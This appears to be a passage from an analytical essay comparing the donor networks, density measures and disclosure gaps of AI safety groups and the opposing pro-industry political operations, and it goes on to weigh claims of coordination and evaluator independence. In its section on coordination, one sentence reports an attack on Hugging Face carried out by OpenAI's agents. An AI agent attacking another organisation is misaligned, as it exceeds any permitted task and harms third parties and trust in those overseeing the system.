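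For Public First, the bodies counted are Public First Action and the three super PACs. The smallest named gift to Leading the Future was $100,000, so a fair first cutoff is $100,000 in total gifts per donor. Nine donors qualify: Anthropic, five of its employees, Michael Cohen, Kate Woolverton and Todor Markov. They have 13 of 36 possible direct ties, based on Anthropic's announcements and Transformer's donor lists.

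The count rises to 24 ties if we follow the recorded transfers, because the Public First super PAC sent money to the other two. We don't follow Anthropic's money beyond Public First Action, because the company barred the use of that money in elections.

| Donors included | Ties included | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | Direct gifts only | 5 of 30 (0.17) | 13 of 36 (0.36) |
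| $100,000 or more | Gifts and transfers | 17 of 30 (0.57) | 24 of 36 (0.67) |
| $1 million or more | Gifts and transfers | 10 of 12 (0.83) | 7 of 12 (0.58) |
| All listed donors | Gifts and transfers | 17 of 30 (0.57) | 40 of 72 (0.56) |
| Any | Each network merged into one body | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Public First is denser with a donation cutoff of $100,000, but Leading the Future is with a cutoff of $1 million. When every listed donor counts, including a radio company employee who gave $150, the two are almost equally dense. A critic or a defender of AI safety could therefore choose a cutoff that supports their argument and still calculate the density correctly.

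Two doubtful links could also change the figures. Building the Future reported no income but probably got its money from the lead committee. Adding that transfer raises Leading the Future from 0.57 to 0.67 in the second row. If Anthropic's money freed up other funds for elections, the company could be linked to all three super PACs, which would raise Public First from 0.67 to 0.75.

Merging affiliates is the better rule for mapping the whole dispute, but it makes density useless for comparing the two operations. The map includes only donors who gave to the merged body, so every possible tie exists and density is always 1.0.

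Projecting the networks, so that two bodies are tied if they share a named donor, reverses the ranking again. With direct gifts alone, no two of Leading the Future's six bodies share a donor, so its density is 0. Three of Public First's four bodies, its super PACs, all share one, so three of six pairs are tied and the density is 0.5. All three ties come from Jan Leike, an Anthropic employee, whose gifts total $600,000, under 1% of what Leading the Future's committees took in. When transfers are also counted, five of Leading the Future's bodies share donors and its density rises to 0.67, while Public First's stays at 0.5.

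The methods for comparing networks also include removing the largest funder, which doesn't change either network's density here. Without Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans still connect the same five bodies, and without Anthropic, Leike still connects the three super PACs. Density ignores the size of the gifts, so this doesn't show that either operation could do without its biggest donor.

A null model adds little for networks this small. It shuffles the direct gifts while keeping the number of bodies each donor supports and the number of donors each body has. Leading the Future's gifts can be arranged in 20 ways, all with a projected density of 0. Public First's gifts from donors of at least $100,000 can be arranged in 449 ways, and in 332 of them more pairs of bodies share a donor than in reality. The direct gifts therefore give no sign that either side's bodies are more interconnected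 than they would be by chance with the same counts.

These calculations cover two political operations, but the density charge is about a whole field of organisations. For the wider networks, the only lists with named funders or participants come from reporters who were following one donor. The five campaigns against AI rules have a density of 1.0 with Andreessen Horowitz and 0.1 without it. Politico's six grantees have a density of 1.0 with Open Philanthropy. Calculating their density without Open Philanthropy would require each grantee's full list of donors, which Politico had no reason to collect.

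There is even less evidence on shared staff and directors. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI and has sat on the board of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance since 2020, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Ryan Greenblatt appears at both Redwood Research and METR. Each links two organisations in the same way, and both examples are known because someone wrote about them. Calculating density would require complete staff and board lists from both sides for the same date.

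### When one side publishes more than the other

Suppose two identical networks each have four funders and four recipients, alternating around a circle, and each funder gives to the two recipients next to it. Funders make eight of the 16 possible gifts, so the two-mode density is 0.5. Four of the six pairs of recipients share a funder, so the projected density is 0.67.

Suppose the first network publishes all its gifts and the second hides a random half of its own. The second network's two-mode density falls by half, to 0.25. Its projected density falls much further, to 0.14 on average. Two recipients appear to share a funder only if both of that funder's gifts are public, and the chance of this is 15 in 70, or 21%. A researcher who projected both networks would find the first almost five times as dense, although they have the same structure.

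The bias can also go the other way and make a network look more concentrated than it is. If two of the four funders hide all their gifts, a researcher may not know they exist. The map then has two funders, four recipients and four gifts, so the two-mode density is still 0.5. But if all the gifts are the same size, the sum of the funders' squared shares doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

The AI safety side discloses more about its philanthropy, mainly through Coefficient Giving's grants database. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Google publish no comparable list, so a map based on published grants would show almost nothing for them. This is probably part of the reason the safety network looks so dense to its critics.

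The opposite is true of election money. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, and Transformer praises them for it despite its sympathy for AI safety. Most of Public First's money comes through a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. A map of shared political donors will therefore miss more ties on the safety side.

The two networks also differ in their payments to contractors. Leading the Future's two party affiliates pay separate Delaware companies. If Campaign Legal Center is right that neither company is a genuine independent vendor, the filings wouldn't show whether the affiliates share a contractor. Public First's affiliates report payments to ordinary political firms. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists Bryson Gillette for Jobs and Democracy PAC, and SRCP Media and Advocacy Marketing for Defending Our Values. The lists don't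 overlap, which is reasonable evidence that Public First's affiliates use different firms.

NOTUS reports that nonprofits running issue advertisements must give the Internal Revenue Service their annual fundraising totals but don't have to make their donors public. Future returns should therefore improve the estimates of how much money is undisclosed, but the public won't know whether it came from one person or thousands unless the groups or their donors choose to disclose that.

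Until then, researchers should use only records that both sides have to file, or report results with and without the extra ones. Using every available record makes the side that disclosed more look denser.

### Are these two separate networks?

The comparison so far has assumed that the two networks are distinct. The disclosed donations support this, since none of the five named donors to Leading the Future's committees appears among Public First's listed donors.

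The boundary is less clear between the companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI share many investors. Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). A Wired analysis reported by NDTV found that about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers had backed both, making up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. Venture capitalists used to regard investing in direct rivals as taboo. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) names Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital among the firms investing in both.

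Whether 90 shared investors is a lot depends on how many investors could have taken part. If each company had picked its investors at random from 5,000 funds, about 14 would have backed both (300 × 230 / 5,000). With a pool of about 770, the same calculation gives 90. Few funds can join financing rounds of this size, so the pool may well be small enough to explain much of the overlap.

An investor with shares in both companies has a reason to want the whole industry to do well but may have no view on preemption. Sequoia's stake in Anthropic doesn't directly pay for Public First's campaigns. Ron Conway is the exception, because he has stakes in both companies and also gave $500,000 to Think Big. If investments count as ties, the two rival political operations are three steps apart: Think Big connects to Conway, Conway to Anthropic, and Anthropic to Public First Action.

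*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest map of such business ties. The researchers searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 developers of AI models, then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The cleaned network covers November 2022 to October 2026 and has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. It counts a relationship again each month it appears, so its density is at most about 0.004, the value if every tie joined a different pair. The researchers checked 50 random relationships against their sources and fully confirmed 45.

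They also used an algorithm to find communities, groups of organisations that share many of the same neighbours. These communities don't match the political sides:

| Community | Prominent members |
|---|---|
| 463 organisations | OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle, SoftBank |
| 430 organisations | Anthropic, Amazon, US federal agencies, Salesforce, Palantir |
| 386 organisations | Mistral AI, Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, Samsung |
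| 214 organisations | Meta, Hugging Face, Midjourney, Fireworks, ARM |

Andreessen Horowitz falls outside OpenAI's community, although its founders and OpenAI's president fund the same super PAC. Palantir is in Anthropic's community, although a Palantir co-founder's firm gave $250,000 to American Mission. The communities also overlap heavily, and 55.4% of all ties run between them. Groups based on investment ties alone are more distinct, which is consistent with the same investors repeatedly backing the same companies.

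Commercial ties connect the two sides of the political dispute, which makes it hard to describe them as closed camps. It is equally hard to describe AI safety as one closed web, because its best-known company does business with nearly everyone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most ties in the part of the map that covers capital.

Cen and colleagues started their search from the model developers, so those companies were bound to look central in that ranking, just as Open Philanthropy was in Politico's story. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A policy nonprofit would appear mainly if it turned up in a document about one of the 36 companies, so the map is unsuitable for measuring either policy network.

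Their results again depend heavily on the measure. They conclude that the industry's network became more concentrated over time, because the top 10% of companies came to hold a larger share of the ties and a standard index of inequality rose. But they also report a rise in the inverse of the sum of squared shares, which indicates less concentration. This inverse is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration. Both trends can occur together when many small companies join a network while the large ones gain ties. The measures count reported relationships instead of dollars, so they can't be compared with the 0.54 for Leading the Future.

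A few political ties also connect the two networks. The anonymous tracker, citing Punchbowl News, reports that Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC backed by the investor Garry Tan and by Chris Larsen. Larsen co-founded Ripple, a major donor to Fairshake, which shares a strategist with Leading the Future. The tracker may be unreliable, since it lists two of Leading the Future's transfers in early 2026 at $89,000 each, while Transformer's figures show $5 million.

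The two operations have also supported some of the same politicians. By June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had recorded $808,000 from Defending Our Values and $221,000 from American Mission supporting Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Leading the Future backed Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whom Public First Action praised in its advertisement. A map that used candidates as nodes would connect the rivals through both men, but a more natural explanation for the overlap is that each side wanted to be on good terms with a likely winner.

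The two sides oppose each other on preemption and binding rules, and they spent more than $20 million fighting each other over Alex Bores. Comparing them as separate networks is therefore still the right way to test the charge that one is denser, as long as the map shows the investors and companies that connect them. Campaign Legal Center goes furthest in treating the two sides as one, by grouping their donors together as "Big AI".

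### Results side by side

The ranges in this table come from the different assumptions above, not from statistical margins of error.

| Measure | AI safety | Opposing network | Which is tighter? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor concentration, super PAC money | Below 0.01 to 0.67 | 0.54 | Unknown | High that the filings can't settle it |
| Donor concentration, super PACs and nonprofits | 0.14 to 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.65 | Unknown | Moderate, because the totals rely on announcements |
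| Donor concentration, research and think tanks | 0.26 to 0.57 | Not measured (0.01 to 0.41 for the climate counter-movement's foundations) | AI safety, probably, compared with the climate case | Low |
| Density, direct gifts from donors of $100,000 or more | 0.36 | 0.17 | AI safety | Low, because it depends on treating affiliates as separate |
| Density, transfers included | 0.56 to 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.83 | Depends on the cutoff | High that the order changes |
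| Density, affiliates merged | 1.0 | 1.0 | Equal by construction | High, but uninformative |
| Pairs of affiliates that share a donor | 0.5 | 0 to 0.67 | Depends on transfers | High that the order changes |
| Density of the wider networks | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | None |
| Shared staff and directors | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | None |

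## If both networks are concentrated, does the criticism of AI safety fail?

Only part of the criticism fails. Critics of AI safety tend to combine three claims: that the field is unusually dense, that dense funding does harm wherever it occurs, and that ties prove coordination or bad faith. Comparing the field with the opposing network can refute only the first.

The Bull Moose Project makes the strongest version of that claim, calling effective altruist donors and Anthropic's people "one of the most concentrated political and philanthropic machines" in modern American history. This is false if many other political networks are as concentrated. AI safety research does have one dominant funder, but which of the two AI networks is more concentrated depends on the measure, so we can't tell from the figures so far whether the claim is true.

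The claim about harm would still hold if the opposing network were twice as dense, because it would then apply to both networks. People who make this claim worry that a dominant donor narrows what a field studies, or that grantees keep quiet about the donor's friends. The best test would be a before-and-after comparison, as in Farrell's climate study. For example, it could measure whether grantees criticise Anthropic less after taking money from someone who owns Anthropic shares.

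Comparing the two networks' densities shows what a consistent critic has to accept, but not whether people coordinate. A critic who treats a shared donor as proof of a plot among AI safety groups has to treat Andreessen Horowitz's part in five campaigns against AI rules the same way.

### "They do it too"

Some people who object to AI safety's connections are not defending the industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too close to AI companies to restrain them, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, condemns a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation". It also argues that philanthropic interest in extinction risk brought governments closer to the companies, because most of the resulting safety work was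 voluntary and industry-led. Showing that Andreessen Horowitz is just as well connected would not answer either criticism.

Comparing the two networks helps readers decide how far to trust each side's evidence, though it excuses neither side. A legislator who discounts a safety group's report because its funders own AI shares should equally discount a think tank's briefing that a technology company paid for. If journalists have mapped only one network, legislators will discount only that side's evidence.

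The comparison is also a fair answer to critics who belong to the opposing network. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) studied the online attacks on AI safety in September 2026 and concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much". Johnston is sympathetic to AI safety but also writes that its well-funded groups deserve scepticism.

### Profit and conviction

Defenders of AI safety often reply that companies spend money to protect their profits, while safety donors give money away because they fear a catastrophe. If so, equal density would be a poor reason to suspect both sides equally. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* says that Marc Andreessen's techno-libertarian agenda "just so happens to benefit his firm's gigantic AI portfolio". Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith that his organisation took up AI safety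 about ten years ago, when others found the subject "really weird". He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack the backing of a majority of voters or a market.

Critics of AI safety question its supporters' motives. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication hostile to effective altruism, points out that many of the 1,200 or more OpenAI and Anthropic employees who asked the White House to slow their companies down are about to become very rich. It expects the companies' stock market listings to release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* that AI firms use unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

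Neither account sorts the donors cleanly. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, so they may profit from the company whose risks their grantees study. Many opponents of regulation probably mean what they say. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for policymakers' belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. People can hold that belief without being paid to. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI appeals to the fear behind it when he says, as quoted by Pixel Envy, that "America will fall behind in the global AI race".

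Cases where belief and profit conflict are the most informative. A slowdown that applied to every leading company would delay income for the employees who asked for it, which counts against greed as their motive. This evidence is weaker if they expect the rules to hurt competitors more. Ahmed's theory predicts that large companies will favour rules that small developers must also obey. California's SB 1047 did not apply to small developers, so it gave large companies no advantage over them, and OpenAI's opposition fits the theory. Anthropic's eventual lukewarm support fits it less well. Andreessen's case is less informative because his stated beliefs and his firm's investments both favour light regulation.

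Motives will become harder to separate as more AI money reaches charities. Smith cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. It notes that "the source is the same handful of companies" whether shareholders or companies give.

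### Researchers who call themselves independent

Both sides have super PACs, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) described the AI safety super PACs as a major funding force. But people don't feel deceived when they learn that two super PACs share a donor, because super PACs exist to pool money for a cause. A research group that tells the public whether an AI model is safe needs a different kind of trust, and the same concentration of funding and personnel may do more damage there.

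This is the best objection to treating the two networks alike. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies it to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, an arrangement like that of resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the letter, the forum calls for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

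Bak-Coleman mapped the forum's members and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which set up evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to the research group Transluce.

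Bak-Coleman judges whether this matters by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving". Most people would trust those evaluators less. His point is about the structure, so replying that a particular donor has moved shares into a charity or that a former OpenAI employee has sold theirs doesn't answer it.

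The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the same case about SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its rating method. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so its ratings don't always favor the companies. The article responds, "The arrangement is the problem, not the output." That is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but a record of harsh ratings should still count as some evidence of independence.

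Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks evaluators from the right, calling them a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Its evidence is much weaker. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration have little bearing on METR's tests of AI models, and government money at least doesn't come from the companies being tested.

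Bak-Coleman's objection stands whatever the opposing network looks like, but density is a bad measure of the problem he describes. Suppose one foundation with no AI investments funds ten evaluators. Every pair shares a funder, so the projected density is 1.0, yet no evaluator depends on an AI company. If ten AI companies each pay for their own evaluator instead, the density is 0, but all ten evaluators have a conflict of interest. A better measure would be the share of an evaluator's income that comes from people who would lose money if it published a damaging report. METR keeps that share down by refusing company money, but some of its funders have been linked to Anthropic investments, and nobody has calculated the share.

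In defence of the arrangement, Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so philanthropy has to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire these experts. This is a good practical reason to put up with the arrangement for now, but it doesn't make the evaluators independent.

The same standard should apply to researchers whose conclusions suit the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article by seventeen academics and others who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted "highly committal" AI policy. Five of the seventeen had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies, including World Labs and Databricks. A note later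 added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not list those affiliations.

Each of the five had a possible conflict of interest, but their ties were to different companies. A map of shared employers would therefore show no industry link between them, and a study that looked only for dense clusters would have missed all five.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from science policy between an "issue advocate", who argues for a particular policy, and an "honest broker", who sets out a wider range of options. A safety group or an industry-funded think tank can be a respectable issue advocate, but readers have reason to complain when it presents itself as an honest broker.

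### Is the climate comparison fair?

The climate counter-movement disputed findings that specialists had largely settled, but experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Opponents of AI rules could therefore object that methods designed to study climate denial make them look like deniers from the start.

Casper and colleagues explicitly compare opposition to AI regulation with earlier industry campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which companies promoted biased science to cast doubt on the danger, then told the public that there wasn't enough evidence to act. To show the similarity, they print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess the sources: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and a 2024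 letter by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

The three do sound alike, but a request for more evidence sounds much the same whether the existing evidence is strong or weak, so an honest scientist and a tobacco lobbyist could use the same sentence. Casper and colleagues also chose four disputes in which the danger was real. To find out how often such requests are a delaying tactic, they would need to include cases where people asked for more evidence and turned out to be right.

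They do warn against a "one-dimensional view" of the people who want more evidence. They quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted new rules to wait until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Both positions favour caution about new rules, but only Casado works for a firm that funds Leading the Future. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but he could still be right.

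Tran and colleagues offer a partial test of the parallel with tobacco. They cite earlier research showing that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer-reviewed. For AI, they analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. About half of the research that commenters cited was peer-reviewed, and every type of commenter used both reviewed and unreviewed work. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. But Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by whether they supported regulation, so opponents and supporters of AI regulation could still differ in the way the two sides did over tobacco.

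Today's AI debate resembles the early climate debate more than the later one. Casper and colleagues compare it with the fossil fuel debate of about 1985. Scientists who first studied warming and the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Opponents of regulation could reasonably ask for more evidence then, and the question was what to do in the meantime.

They answer by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, for example by banning its release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report accidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because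 they produce the missing evidence. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted one of fifteen such process measures and the European Union nine.

This distinction makes it easier to judge the argument from weak evidence without calling anyone a denier. The AI Now Institute describes SB 1047 as basic documentation and review requirements. If that is accurate, uncertainty about AI risk was a weaker objection to SB 1047 than it would be to a ban on training large models. Companies can still object that paperwork is expensive, or that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a little optimistic, since politicians also pass laws for other reasons.

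### Safety work as a way to avoid regulation

Another problem with the climate comparison is that either AI network could be cast as the counter-movement. Ahmed, for example, sees the extinction warnings as an industry campaign. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue more carefully that companies can use safety research to discourage binding rules.

Yew and Judge start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce the burden of the law. A company can design a product to avoid an existing rule, or it can influence future rules to make them less burdensome. Yew and Judge argue that safety tests, alignment techniques and open-source releases can all influence future rules by steering regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to stop a wildfire from spreading.

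Safety tests are their clearest example. Companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to support a voluntary promise, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they also say the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, while detailed laws are still postponed.

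Open-source releases can work in a similar way. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California to add exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Google had earlier asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. That doesn't prove Google's request caused the exemption. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group hasn't captured the regulator.

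Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail or that their developers are insincere. A safety test can protect the public and also help a company argue against a law. Both researchers are affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety, so at least some people inside the field publicly criticise how companies use its research.

Anthropic is hard to put on one side. In 2024 it argued for a looser bill because safety science was immature, and by 2026 it was paying for campaigns in favour of binding rules. A map that sorts organisations bill by bill can show both positions. The names "movement" and "counter-movement" matter little to the comparison, because swapping them would leave every network density and donor share the same.

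### What would show coordination?

On 29 October 2026 the student newspaper The Stanford Review accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the companies disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills. On 28 July, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

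Most of Wang's evidence consists of ties. Hedley has had an account on an effective altruism forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He was a director at Longview, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but he joined in 2024, after FTX collapsed. Steven Adler, who also leads Guidelight, donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Wang also mentions that Lieu and Obernolte have received donations from Anthropic. Two years earlier, Politico had presented both men as examples of the industry's success in changing minds.

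The letter does show coordination, since it publicly credits two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, with "organizational support". But Wang's account of these ties doesn't show that anyone planned the campaign before the Hugging Face attack, which is what "premeditated" would normally mean.

Johnston's study of the backlash against AI safety has a similar weakness. He collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine surged after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, announced his resignation on 8 September in posts viewed more than 170 million times. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House. Others, including a few on the left, had no known industry ties.

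A resignation that famous could have led all these people to post at once without anyone organising them. Johnston also found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so their messages were bound to be similar. A stronger study would compare these accounts with equally active ones that follow AI news, then check whether the accounts with industry ties posted earlier or repeated unusual phrases that had not yet appeared in public.

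Journalists can also be too quick to infer coordination from a handful of posts. In November 2025, technology leaders rushed to defend David Sacks after a New York Times report on his business interests. Gizmodo wrote that it looked "as if someone hit up the group chat". They may have coordinated, but Sacks also has many friends who could have read the report and defended him independently.

Agreement between organisations is weak evidence of coordination when a donor has chosen them for their views. Suppose ten groups decide independently whether to support a bill, and each has a 90% chance of supporting it because it already favours regulation. All ten will support it about 35% of the time. If each had only a 50% chance, all ten would support it about 0.1% of the time. A critic who assumed a 50% chance for groups that already favour regulation would mistake an ordinary result for evidence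 of a conspiracy.

Better evidence would have to rule out these simpler explanations:

| Evidence | What would count | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drafts | Nearly identical passages in separate submissions, or files with the same author | A public template that anyone could copy |
| Instructions | Messages or contracts telling a group what position to take | Ordinary grant conditions, such as reporting how it spent the money |
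| Synchronised positions | Grantees change their position soon after their donor does, while similar groups with other donors don't | News that changed everyone's mind |

Both sides submit public comments, so these are a good place to look for shared drafts. Tran and colleagues treated exact and near-duplicate comments as the product of mass campaigns and removed them from their data. Researchers studying coordination would keep those comments and find out who sent them. Instructions are harder to find, since they usually become public through leaks, lawsuits or former employees.

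Even proof that groups coordinate wouldn't show bad faith, because groups that share a goal often write joint letters and can believe every word. People act in bad faith when they say things they know to be false or hide a motive that would change how others judge their advice. In October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups called this an attempt at intimidation. A list of donors can't show which side is right.

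Some of the evidence in the tobacco dispute came from insiders. Casper and colleagues describe S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign to delay action on smoking. Green later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". His testimony about the campaign is much stronger evidence than the fact that the company employed him.
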